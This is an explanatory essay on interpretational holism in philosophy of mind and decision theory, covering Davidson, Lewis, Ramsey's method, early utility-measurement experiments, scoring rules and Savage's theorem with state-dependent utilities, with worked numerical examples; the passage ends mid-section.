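# Interpretational holism about belief, desire and content

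## What does it mean to say that beliefs and desires cannot be measured separately?

Interpretational holism is the view that we cannot work out an agent's beliefs, its desires and the content of its thoughts one at a time, because any assumption about one changes how we read the others. Philosophers more often call it the holism of the mental, or of the attitudes. Its best-known statements are Donald Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970) and David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974). The idea also matters outside philosophy. An economist who estimates what shoppers value from what they buy has to assume something about what the shoppers think they are buying, and a court that infers a motive from conduct has to assume something about what the defendant knew.

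An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* shows the difficulty in everyday life. Jay wants to avoid Sally, hears that she will be at a party, and so stays at home. But his absence would make just as much sense if he wanted to see Sally and had heard that she was not coming. The two explanations give Jay opposite desires and opposite beliefs. An observer who already knew his belief could infer his desire, and vice versa, but could infer neither from his absence alone.

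### Attitudes, credences and utilities

Philosophers call states like Jay's propositional attitudes. To have one is to believe, want, fear or hope that something is the case. The content of an attitude is what it is about, and one specifies it by saying how the world would have to be for the belief to be true or the desire to be satisfied. A belief and a desire can have the same content, as when a farmer believes that it will rain and also wants it to rain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual way to tell the two apart, called "direction of fit", which is that a belief ought to match the world, whereas the world has to come to match a desire.

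Beliefs and desires both come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). A utility is a degree of desire for an outcome, measured on a scale whose zero and unit, as Lewis notes, are arbitrary. Temperature is the standard comparison, since the choice between the Celsius and Fahrenheit zeros is also arbitrary. A utility of 40 therefore means nothing on its own, but comparisons of differences are meaningful. For instance, the step from one outcome to a second may be twice as large as the step from the second to a third.

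Decision theory joins the two quantities in a single formula. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

where s runs over the ways the world might be, P(s) is the agent's credence in s, and U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a and s is the case. In words: take each way things might be, multiply how likely the agent thinks it is by how much the agent would like the result, and add up. A rational agent, on the standard theory, picks an act for which the sum is highest. This may look like a specialist's instrument, but Lewis regarded it as common sense put in order, a tidy version of the platitude that people do what they think will get them what they want. He did not suppose that real people live up to it exactly. Edward Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defence of Lewis's theory, quotes letters in which Lewis calls the formula psychologically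 unrealistic and says only that people somehow come near it.

This formula multiplies belief by desire, so raising one and lowering the other can leave the choice unchanged.

### The doctor's decision

A doctor has a feverish patient who may or may not have an infection. She can order no further tests and must decide whether to give a drug that cures infections but has unpleasant side effects. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a formal treatment of this choice, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate in terms of expected utility. (In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) Pauker and Kassirer deal with the case where the doctor can also order a test first, which calls for two thresholds and not one.)

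Let p be her credence that the patient has an infection. There are four possible outcomes: she treats an infected patient (utility U₁), treats an uninfected one (U₂), leaves an infected patient untreated (U₃), or leaves an uninfected one alone (U₄). Treating has an expected utility of pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂. Not treating has pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄. Rearranging, treatment comes out ahead when

p × (U₁ − U₃) > (1 − p) × (U₄ − U₂)

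The difference B = U₁ − U₃ is the loss from missing an infection, by her own valuation, and H = U₄ − U₂ is the loss from treating needlessly. She treats when pB > (1 − p)H, which is when p is above 1/(1 + B/H). Only the ratio of the losses matters, as it should if the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary.

Now suppose an observer sees her give the drug and wants to know what she thinks. An interpretation is a complete assignment of beliefs, desires and contents to an agent. Here are two interpretations of her.

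| | Even odds, moderate worry | Long odds, great worry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credence in infection | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cost of missed infection to cost of needless treatment | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Expected cost of not treating | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Expected cost of treating | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Treats when credence is above | 1/3 | 1/11 |

She treats in both cases. For any credence above zero, a high enough cost ratio makes treatment the better act. At a credence of 0.01, the ratio has to be more than 99 to 1. Even an observer who knew that she was indifferent between treating and not treating would learn only that the cost ratio equals (1 − p)/p, and many combinations of credence and cost ratio satisfy that equation. The difference between the two doctors still matters in practice. A colleague who thinks she prescribes too freely should show the moderately worried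 doctor figures on how rare infections are. The other doctor already thinks that infection is unlikely, so the colleague would do better to talk to her about side effects.

Asking her would not settle the matter by itself. If she says it is fifty-fifty whether the patient has an infection, her answer puts her in the left-hand column only if she means by "infection" what the observer means, and this is the third unknown. Suppose that we use the word for bacterial infections alone and she uses it for viral ones too. Her fifty per cent might then be the sum of a credence of 0.1 that the illness is bacterial and 0.4 that it is viral. If she also thinks that the drug does nothing against a virus, she is prescribing it because of the 0.1 chance of a bacterial infection. That puts her in the right-hand column, with a cost ratio of 10 to 1, even though her words and her prescription are the same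 in both cases.

Something close to this happens in real medicine. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss patients who have had one deep vein clot and may have another. If "the disease" means a new clot, the patient may or may not have it. If it means the standing tendency to form clots, the patient certainly has it (p = 1), and what is uncertain is whether it will do any harm. Where events such as a new clot themselves define the disease, they argue, the classic threshold counts those events twice, and the doctor should use a threshold for the risk of the event instead. Write H for the harm of treatment, R for the share of bad events that treatment prevents and M for the risk of such an event without treatment. The classic threshold for the probability of disease is H/(R × M), and the threshold for the risk of the event is H/R, which can never be higher. With invented figures of H = 0.02, R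 = 0.8 and M = 0.25, the first is 10 per cent and the second is 2.5 per cent. They suggest that this may explain part of the gap between what the threshold model recommends and what doctors do. If they are right, an observer who assumes the wrong sense of "disease" could easily credit a doctor with strange values when her values are ordinary.

### Three claims

People who deny that belief and desire can be measured separately may have any of three claims in mind, each bolder than the last.

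The most modest version of the claim is about evidence: anything taken as a sign of one attitude is a sign of it only given assumptions about others. Davidson holds that beliefs cannot be assigned to a person "one by one", however plain the signs seem. He imagines trying to define in purely behavioural terms a man's belief that there is life on Mars. If the man says "Yes" when asked, this shows that he has the belief only if he understands English, spoke on purpose and was responding to the question as a question, and each of these conditions involves something mental. The same is true of the doctor if a late laboratory result comes back negative and she stops the drug. If she takes a negative result to be 0.7 times as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one, a credence of 0.5 drops to about 0.41, still above the threshold of 1/3, while a credence of 0.1 drops to about 0.07,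 below the threshold of 1/11. Her stopping would then be evidence that she thought infection unlikely but worried about it greatly. But if she trusts the test more and puts the ratio at 0.4, a credence of 0.5 drops to about 0.29, and she stops on either interpretation. Her stopping therefore separates the two interpretations only if the observer assumes something about a further belief, how good she thinks the test is.

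Even if beliefs and desires cannot be measured separately, there could still be one right answer about what a person believes and desires, which patient inquiry would find. Kirk Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, points out that scientists test all theories as wholes, including theories of comets, and nobody concludes from this that the nature of each comet depends on other comets.

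The claim about underdetermination goes further. It is that more than one division into belief and desire would still fit even if the observer had complete evidence, meaning everything the doctor has done or said and everything she would do or say in any other situation. (What should count as complete is open to question, since a record of choices is much less than a full physical description of a person, including the brain.) Davidson thinks that several theories of a person may do about equally well, and that "there may be no objective grounds for choice" between them. Underdetermination, where the evidence fits several interpretations, is different from indeterminacy, where no fact decides between them. Someone could accept that no evidence would distinguish the two doctors and still insist that she is one of them and not the other. Davidson did not take that view. According to the Stanford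 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature without disagreeing about anything.

The boldest claim is that belief, desire and content cannot be defined apart from one another. Davidson approaches it through the measurement of length. Nobody can assign a length to one object unless a whole theory holds of objects of that sort, including the rule that if a is longer than b and b is longer than c, then a is longer than c. With attitudes, he says, each case tests a theory, but an attitude also has its content because of its place in the pattern. Lewis reached a similar position differently. He held that common-sense psychology implicitly defines its own terms, and Elliott quotes his later description of the result as "a package deal". Very roughly, a belief is a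 state that leads an agent to do what would satisfy the agent's desires if the belief were true, and a desire is a state that leads an agent to do what would bring about its object if the agent's beliefs were true. Each definition uses the other term, so neither can be given first.

These claims are easy to confuse, but accepting one does not commit anyone to the others. Lewis accepted joint definition but hoped that underdetermination has a limit, conjecturing that at most one interpretation could meet every constraint perfectly. Joint definition also does not imply that each of a person's thoughts depends on every other. Ludwig reserves the term "content holism" for that extreme doctrine, on which two people could share one thought only if they shared all their thoughts, and he doubts that anyone has seriously held it.

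Interpretational holism also differs from meaning holism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines as the view that the meanings of all the words in a language are interdependent, so that changing one changes all the others. The three claims above concern how an agent's beliefs, desires and contents relate to one another, and they could apply to an agent without language.

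### The interpreter

Much of the literature presents these questions through an imaginary interpreter who has to make sense of someone from scratch. In Lewis's version, the interpreter starts with every physical fact about a person called Karl, down to the charges of his particles, but no facts about his beliefs, desires or meanings, and has to derive these from the physical facts. Lewis says this "mighty knower" is a way of dramatising his question, which is how the physical facts about Karl determine the mental ones. The answer doesn't depend on how patient or intelligent anyone is. Interpretationism gives the interpreter a larger role, because it holds that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them. On this view, the best interpretation settles what Karl believes and desires rather than uncovering an independent fact about his mind. According to the Stanford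 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, most philosophers of mind instead take a typical belief to involve a representation in the believer's head with the same content as the belief. Elliott reads Davidson as an interpretationist but warns against simply classing Lewis as one too, partly because philosophers disagree about what the term means. Lewis took beliefs and desires to be real inner states that cause behaviour, and he identified them by the role such states typically play in creatures of Karl's kind. Karl might therefore believe himself a fool even though the best interpretation of Karl alone, considered apart from other people, would not include that belief.

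## What happens when an experimenter fixes one quantity to measure the other?

Psychologists and economists who tried to measure credence and utility had mostly a record of bets to work from, which is much less than Lewis's interpreter has, who knows every physical fact about Karl. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, explain why that record is hard to interpret. If people believed the stated odds exactly and valued every extra cent as much as the last, they would always take the bet with the higher average payout. They don't, so at least one of the two assumptions is false. The early experimenters assumed that one of them was true to measure how far people depart from the other.

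In *An Experimental Study of the Auction-Value of an Uncertain Outcome*, Preston and Baratta (1948) kept the assumption about money. They auctioned chances of winning a prize and inferred the bidders' probabilities from the prices. According to Davidson and his co-authors, Preston and Baratta calculated that people treat a chance of 0.25 as if it were 0.195.

Three years later Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, kept the assumption about the odds. Nine Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard gambled over about four months, with a dollar to play with at the start of each hour. A player could refuse an offer, in which case nothing happened, or accept it and either lose five cents or win some amount x, depending on a roll of poker dice. The experimenters varied x until the player accepted about half the time, and they counted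 that as indifference. (Becker (1964) traces this rule to a postulate associated with Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of the measurement of sensation.) They set the utility of no change at 0 and the utility of losing five cents at −1. If p is the chance of losing, indifference then means that

0 = p × (−1) + (1 − p) × U(x), so U(x) = p/(1 − p)

When the dice make the player lose two times in three, the prize that only just tempts her has a utility of 2. Mosteller and Nogee plotted nine points of each player's utility curve by changing the odds and repeating the search. At every point, they used the stated probability where the formula calls for the player's own credence. The players had plenty of help in getting the odds right, since each had a card showing whether accepting an offer was better or worse on average than refusing it, but none of them followed the card throughout.

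Mosteller and Nogee knew that they could instead have held the value of money fixed and used the same data to calculate subjective probabilities. Davidson and colleagues saw no more reason to hold the probabilities fixed than to hold the value of money fixed.

### The same bets read in two ways

Suppose an experimenter offers Ruth various chances of winning a dollar and, for each one, finds the sure sum she considers equally good. The figures are invented, though the top row is close to what Preston and Baratta found.

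| Stated chance of a dollar | Sure sum that Ruth finds equally good | Her credence, if every cent is worth the same to her | Utility of the sum, if she believes the odds (nothing = 0, a dollar = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 4 | 20¢ | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 2 | 50¢ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 in 4 | 80¢ | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Both right-hand columns come from one equation: Ruth's credence in winning, multiplied by the utility of a dollar, equals the utility of the sure sum. If we assume with Preston and Baratta that every cent is worth the same to her, her beliefs are odd, because she thinks unlikely wins are even less likely than they are and likely wins more likely. If we instead assume with Mosteller and Nogee that she believes the odds, her tastes are odd, because the thirty cents between 20¢ and 50¢ are worth only as much to her as the first twenty.

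Neither column contains anything that shows it is the wrong one. The credences of 0.20 and 0.80 add up to 1, as credences in a chance and its opposite should, and the utilities rise with the money. Mixtures of the two columns also fit. For example, Ruth could have a credence of 0.22 in the one-in-four chance and give 20¢ a utility of 0.22.

One more offer, however, would distinguish the two columns. Suppose Ruth can choose between a coin toss paying 80¢ or nothing and one paying 50¢ or 20¢. If every cent is worth the same to her, she will choose the first, because its payoffs add up to 80¢ and the other's to only 70¢. If she believes the odds, the utilities add up to 0.75 for each toss and she will not care which she gets. This works because both columns give her a credence of one half in the coin, so her credence makes no difference to the comparison. But a real subject might not consider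 heads and tails equally likely. The experimenter therefore needs a way to find an event that the subject believes to degree one half, without knowing beforehand how much she wants anything.

### Ramsey's method

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had described a way to do this in "Truth and Probability" in 1926. According to Richard Bradley's *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Ramsey wanted to separate the effect of an agent's beliefs on her choices from the effect of her desires. He did it in three steps.

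He began with what he called an ethically neutral proposition. The phrase has little to do with ethics. It means a proposition whose truth or falsity is of no consequence to the agent in itself, such as that a stranger's coin will land heads. Take two prizes that she does not like equally, say a bicycle and an umbrella. Offer her the bicycle if the coin lands heads and the umbrella if it lands tails, or the same prizes the other way round. If she is indifferent between these offers, and P is her credence in heads, then

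P × U(bicycle) + (1 − P) × U(umbrella) = P × U(umbrella) + (1 − P) × U(bicycle)

which rearranges to (2P − 1) × (U(bicycle) − U(umbrella)) = 0. The difference between the utilities is not zero, because she likes one prize better. So 2P − 1 must be zero, and P is one half. The experimenter has measured a credence while knowing nothing about her desires except that she is not indifferent between a bicycle and an umbrella.

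With such a coin in hand, the experimenter can start on utilities. Suppose she is indifferent between a toss for x or y and a toss for u or v, where x and u are the prizes for heads. The two halves cancel, leaving U(x) + U(y) = U(u) + U(v), or

U(x) − U(u) = U(v) − U(y)

In words, the step from u to x is as big for her as the step from y to v. If Ruth is indifferent between the two coin tosses above, for example, the step from nothing to 20¢ is as big for her as the step from 50¢ to 80¢. An experimenter who finds enough equal steps can lay them end to end to build a utility scale.

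Only now does the experimenter turn to other credences. For any further proposition q, look for a prize m such that she is indifferent between having m for certain and having a if q is true and b if it is false. Then

P(q) = (U(m) − U(b)) / (U(a) − U(b))

For Ruth, q is that she wins on the one-in-four chance, m is 20¢, a is a dollar and b is nothing. If the coin tosses show that the value she places on 20¢ is a quarter of the way from the value of nothing to that of a dollar, her credence is 0.25; if it is a fifth of the way, her credence is 0.20. The experimenter can therefore tell from her preferences which column of the table describes her, without assuming either that she believes the odds or that she values every cent equally.

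The experimenter still has to assume that the subject ranks offers by their expected utility, since otherwise the terms would not cancel. Ramsey's definition also presupposes that her credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out. Someone with a credence of only 0.4 in heads and 0.4 in tails would also pass the test with the bicycle and the umbrella. The halfway point would then be wrong, and she would undervalue any offer that depended on the coin relative to a sure thing.

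A prize's value can also depend on whether q is true. An umbrella is worth more to the subject if it rains, so when q is the proposition that it will rain, the formula for P(q) mixes her opinion about the weather with her wish to stay dry. Some philosophers doubt that any proposition is ethically neutral in the strict sense. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott constructs a representation theorem (a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described by a credence function and a utility function) that doesn't require such propositions. Finally, the subject must understand the offers as the experimenter means them.

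### The marked die

Ramsey gave only a sketch, and apparently nobody tried it on real people for almost thirty years. In an interview in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson says he found Ramsey's result independently while learning decision theory from two Stanford colleagues, the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the logician J. C. C. McKinsey. He adds that Suppes was quicker to see what could be done with it. Davidson and Suppes's *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (1956) supplied axioms that need only a finite number of prizes, which brought the theory nearer to something a laboratory could use. In *Memories of Donald Davidson*, Suppes recalls that both men were naive about running experiments when they began to plan one in late 1953 or early 1954. Sidney Siegel, of Pennsylvania State University, joined them, and after the 1955 report they published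 their work as a book, *Decision Making* (1957).

Their subjects were nineteen male students who had asked Stanford's employment service for dull work at a dollar an hour. When a student arrived to do stapling, the experimenters told him that a subject had cancelled and that he could gamble with his two dollars of wages instead. If he lost them all, he would have to staple for the rest of the two hours without pay. (Without telling the students, they had promised the employment service that nobody would average less than two dollars a session.)

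The experimenters had trouble finding an ethically neutral event. They tried a coin, then the odd and even numbers on a die, then two coins that might or might not match, but each time most people in the pilot studies preferred one outcome. They finally had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, because earlier research had found that such syllables remind people of practically nothing. To test the die, they made one syllable pay slightly more. A student might choose between winning 5¢ on ZOJ and winning 6¢ on ZEJ, with a loss of 5¢ if he was wrong. All nineteen students always chose the extra cent, whichever syllable it was on, so any liking they had for a syllable was worth less than a cent to them.

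Even so, this indifference was easily disturbed. If a syllable came up three times running, most students bet as if it had become less likely. Some lost their indifference merely because the experimenters had attached the better prizes to one syllable several times in a row. The experimenters therefore rotated three dice with different syllables, and when measuring utilities they threw no dice until the student had finished choosing.

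To build the utility scale, the experimenters gave losing 4¢ a utility of −1 and winning 6¢ a utility of +1. They then looked for a loss, c, that made the student indifferent between losing 4¢ for certain and letting the die decide between winning 6¢ and losing c. Since each side of the die has a credence of one half, the utility of c must be −3. They next looked for a gain, d, that made a throw for d or c as good as a throw for winning 6¢ or losing 4¢, which gives d a utility of +3. They found amounts at −5 and +5 in the same way. In their worked example, the student compares a throw for +12¢ or x with a throw for +6¢ or −11¢. He takes the first throw when x is a loss of 16¢ or 17¢ and the second when it is a loss of 18¢ or 20¢. The experimenters found only a pair of bounds for each amount, never a point of exact indifference, and the bounds tended to widen as each search built on the one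 before.

So far, almost anybody's choices would have produced a set of numbers, which was one of Davidson and colleagues' main complaints about Mosteller and Nogee. If four sums of money have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, then the step from the lowest to the third must be twice the step from the third to the highest, and many other comparisons must hold. Each comparison predicts a choice. In Davidson and colleagues' own experiment, for example, a throw for the amounts with utilities of +1 and −5 had to be as good as a throw for those with utilities of −1 and −3. They argued that until somebody has checked a fair sample of these predictions, there is no reason to think that the numbers measure utility.

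Fifteen of the nineteen students passed the checks. Of the four who failed, two had not really wanted to gamble with their pay. The other two were tense, asked for advice and remarked that they were being unsystematic.

Twelve of the fifteen had utility curves that were not straight lines, so Preston and Baratta's assumption was false of them. If every cent were worth the same to a person, the amounts at +3 and +5 on the utility scale would be 16¢ and 26¢. For one student they were 16–18¢ and 43–50¢, and for another only 8–10¢ and 11–15¢. The curves also correctly predicted choices that average payouts did not. One student chose between a gamble that would lose him 4¢ or win him x and one that would win him 6¢ or 11¢. Going by average payout, he should have preferred the first only when x exceeded 21¢. His utility curve predicted that he would switch to it somewhere between 14¢ and 18¢, and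 he did.

When the experimenters measured eight of the students again a few days or weeks later, the old and new bounds overlapped in 42 of 48 comparisons. Four of the six mismatches came from one foreign student who had some difficulty with English. The experimenters thought his English might be the reason, so they were already considering that what looked like odd preferences might be a misunderstanding of the offers.

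In the last stage, the experimenters measured a credence. They used a die with two rounded ends, which could land on any of four faces, each with a real chance of 1 in 4. A student with a credence of exactly 0.25 in a given face should be indifferent between two bets, because each has an expected utility of zero. The first bet gives him the amount with utility +3 if the face comes up and the amount with utility −1 if it doesn't. The second gives him the amount with utility −3 if the face comes up and the amount with utility +1 if it doesn't. If he was not indifferent, they altered the amount with utility −1 until he was. If u is the utility of the altered amount, his credence is (1 − u)/(7 − u), which equals 0.25 when u is −1. They did this with three different sets of amounts, since a real credence should not depend on the stakes.

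Seven students took part, but two of them gave three answers that could not all be right. The bounds for the other five were 0.23–0.27, 0.19–0.21, 0.17–0.18, 0.13–0.23 and 0.21–0.24, and their midpoints average 0.206. This is close to Preston and Baratta's 0.195, although Preston and Baratta assumed that every cent is worth the same and these experimenters did not. Mosteller and Nogee, however, seem to have found that people do not treat a chance of one quarter as lower than it is. Data from five students and a single event cannot settle the disagreement, and Davidson and his co-authors said they included the figures mainly to illustrate the method.

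Moscati (2016), a historian of economics, notes that both teams concluded that utility is measurable and that their findings supported expected utility theory. This seems fair for the Stanford experiment, though the experimenters left out a lot. They skipped nearly all the predictions in which one option was a sure thing, because a person who enjoys or dislikes gambling will not treat a bet and a sure thing even-handedly. They could not avoid one such comparison, the one that fixes c, and they had to adjust the result for a third of the students. Royden, Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*, later gave gambling its own utility. The method also needs prizes that come in small steps, which suits money but not, say, careers. When Suppes and Walsh (1959) measured utility again in *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement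 of Utility*, they took the chances as known for convenience, although Ramsey had shown how to avoid that assumption.

### What Davidson made of the experiments

Davidson and his colleagues tested a theory about preferences, but they could observe only choices. They admitted in their report that it is hard to see how anyone could test whether a man's preferences have a certain structure if those preferences change during the test. This caused little difficulty in their own sessions because the students hardly ever changed their minds about an offer. The problem became more pressing in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak 1958), which starts from the observation that people do not always choose the same way between the same options, even if nothing relevant seems to have changed. Davidson and Marschak turned to a theory in which preferences make a choice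 more or less probable.

In a later essay, Davidson recalled another series of experiments, which he ran with the psychologist Merrill Carlsmith. They asked people to make the same choices repeatedly, disguised the choices so that nobody would remember their earlier answers, and paid nothing until the end. At first people were often inconsistent, choosing one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. These inconsistencies gradually disappeared over the sessions. Davidson concluded that merely making choices changes later choices, so a theory that treats preferences as fixed could not predict them accurately even under careful control. Yet when he took each person's real preference in a pair to be the option they had chosen more often overall, hardly any inconsistency remained. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental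 psychology.

The same choices refute the theory if each one expresses a preference, but fit it well if some of them are slips. We therefore need some further basis for deciding which are slips. By the time he wrote the essays in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson firmly distinguished a formal theory, which describes an abstract structure, from its empirical interpretation, which involves finding that structure in an actual person. The formal theory allows no inconsistency, so anyone who applies it to real people has to make allowances, using their own standards of what is reasonable.

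Not everyone draws this conclusion from the experiments. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, argues that in Davidson's early work with Suppes the assumption of rationality was a practical way around methodological problems, not a condition that every interpretation must meet. She thinks psychologists still use it that way, with good reason, although later research has undermined the theory itself. Suppes continued to do experiments, and he wrote in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* that he and Davidson had come to disagree about psychology and about science in general.

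### Paying people to report their credences

An experimenter who wants a credence might prefer simply to ask for it, and to pay in such a way that an honest answer is the most profitable one. Statisticians call a payment scheme of this kind a proper scoring rule. The most familiar is the quadratic rule, a version of which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r of rain. She receives 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if it rains and 1 − r² dollars if it stays dry. If her credence in rain is p, her expected payment is

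p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²]

The slope of this with respect to r is zero at the best report. That gives p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, so r = p, which means she does best to report exactly what she thinks.

But this assumes, as Preston and Baratta did, that every cent is worth the same to her. Suppose that her utility for money is its square root, so that she needs four dollars to be twice as happy as one dollar makes her. Let her credence in rain be 0.8. She now wants to maximise

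0.8 × √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2 × √(1 − r²)

and the maximum is at about r = 0.74. The reason is easy to see from the payments. An honest report of 0.8 would bring her 96¢ if it rained and 36¢ if it did not. By reporting 0.74 she receives about 93¢ or 46¢. She gives up three cents in the likely case to gain ten in the unlikely one, which lowers her average payment slightly but raises her expected utility.

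An experimenter who believes her report will think that her credence is 0.74, and someone who has that credence and values every cent equally would give the same answer. For this forecaster to report 0.8, her credence would have to be about 0.87. The only credence strictly between 0 and 1 that she reports accurately is one half, where the two payments are equal, so scoring rules are reliable at the same credence as Ramsey's method.

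Economists have tried two main ways of removing the bias. In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Theo Offerman, Joep Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) correct the reports afterwards. They first ask each person to report on events with known odds. If the forecaster reports 0.74 for an event with a stated chance of 80 per cent, then a report of 0.74 about rain counts as 0.8. No one has to work out her utility curve. But the correction works only if she believes the stated chance, and if she treats rain and an event with a stated chance of 80 per cent alike when she believes they are equally likely.

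In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui change the payment instead. The forecaster can win only one prize, say ten dollars, and a better score gives her a better chance of winning it. Because she gets either the prize or nothing, her expected utility rises linearly with her chance of winning, whatever the shape of her utility curve. Honest reporting is then best for her if she wants the prize, maximises expected utility, and values the prize equally whether or not it rains.

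This solves the problem of risk aversion in theory, but many people do not seem to respond to the incentives as the theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson found that people who received information about the binarized payments reported less truthfully than people who did not, and that the false reports leaned towards one half. They could recognise a false report because they had told participants the odds and assumed, as Mosteller and Nogee had in 1951, that participants believed what they were told.

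## Would a complete record of preferences settle both belief and desire?

Even a complete and perfectly consistent list of someone's preferences, including preferences between options that nobody will ever offer her, may not settle both what she believes and how much she wants things. Such a list would avoid the practical limits of experiments, which collect a few dozen choices from people who tire, make slips and misread instructions. Many decision theorists have thought it would settle both, because the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that such a list yields exactly one set of credences. His proof is sound, but it relies on an assumption about desire that nobody can check against the list.

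### From preferences to numbers

Savage's result is a representation theorem. Such a theorem proves that numbers can describe a person's preferences, and usually comes with a uniqueness result about how much those numbers could vary and still describe the same preferences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* begins with the simple case of a person who can compare any two options in a finite set and whose preferences never run in a circle. We can then give each option a number so that she always prefers the option with the higher number. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will work, but so will 300, 2 and 1, because the numbers represent only the order of her preferences.

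We learn more if she also ranks lotteries. Suppose she is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If she ranks lotteries by their expected utility, Bangkok's utility must be three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated general conditions under which this method works, and the utilities they obtained are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. However, the lotteries in their theorem have known chances. Like Mosteller and Nogee in their gambling experiment, they could measure desire because they took belief as given.

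### What Savage proved

Savage set out to derive belief and desire together. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he begins with a set of states (ways the world might be) and a set of consequences (things that might happen to the agent). An act assigns a consequence to every state. Betting ten dollars on rain, for example, assigns a gain to the rainy states and a loss to the dry ones. The agent ranks all such acts.

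Savage's conditions on the ranking are mostly easy to accept. The agent can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive. If two acts have the same consequences in some of the states, her preference between them depends only on the other states (Savage called this the sure-thing principle). If she prefers one consequence to another, she does so whichever state obtains. And if she would rather win a prize if it rains than win it if the home team wins, she would have the same preference for any other prize. This last condition connects her preferences to her beliefs, since the natural explanation of her preference is that she thinks rain likelier than a home win. Given a few technical conditions, which among other things let one divide the states as finely as one likes, Savage proved that exactly one credence function and one utility function (up to the choice of zero and unit)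 represent her as maximising expected utility.

The word "one" needs a qualification. Suppose that Ana is indifferent between receiving $2 if it rains tomorrow and receiving $1 if it stays dry, and that in either kind of weather two dollars are worth twice as much to her as one. Write r for the worth of a dollar to her when it rains and d for its worth when it is dry. Then

P(rain) × 2r = P(dry) × d

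If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, r and d cancel, and her credence in rain is 1/3. But perhaps she will spend the money at an outdoor fair that closes in the rain, so a dollar is worth twice as much to her in dry weather. Then d = 2r, and her credence in rain is 1/2. A credence of 0.9 would also fit if a dollar were worth eighteen times as much to her in dry weather.

The same can be done with any number of states and any acts. Choose new credences P′(s), whatever they are, as long as each is above zero wherever the old one was and they add up to 1. Then correct the utilities state by state:

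U′(a, s) = U(a, s) × P(s) / P′(s)

If we multiply the credence in each state by some factor and divide the utility in that state by the same factor, their product stays the same. Every act therefore keeps its expected utility, and the agent keeps all her preferences. Economists call a utility that varies with the state state-dependent. Savage's credences are unique only among descriptions in which utility doesn't vary with the state.

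One of his conditions requires Ana to rank consequences in the same way in every state. Her fair satisfies this condition, since she prefers two dollars to one whether it is rainy or dry. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, blames a widespread misunderstanding on the similarity between the phrases "state-independent preferences" and "state-independent utilities". If preferences are state-independent, then a description with state-independent utilities exists, but it doesn't follow that this description is the true one. Every rival description predicts exactly the same preferences, so no addition to the list of preferences could show that it is.

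Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, illustrate the problem with two currencies. In a simplified version, the only uncertainty is whether a dollar will buy 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first case and receiving a dollar in the second. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that her credence in each is 1/2. But she must also be indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second, so an observer who assumes that a yen is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that her credence in the first is 2/3. Each observer can apply Savage's theorem correctly and find a unique credence function, but which one he finds depends on whether he states the prizes in dollars or in yen.

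The economist Robert Aumann raised the difficulty in a letter to Savage, who replied that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas).

Savage also needs the agent to have preferences about every possible assignment of consequences to states, including "constant acts", which bring about the same consequence whatever happens. Many constant acts make no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have since obtained essentially the same result with only two of them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, reply that even two are too many. If Karla thinks that a meteorite might soon kill everyone, a constant act would have to give her the same consequence whether that happened or humanity survived for another 200,000 years.

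### Finding out what a dollar is worth in each state

For some purposes, such as predicting how Ana will bet on the weather, we can use any of the descriptions. But to know whether she will take an umbrella, or whether she is too gloomy about the forecast, we need her actual credence.

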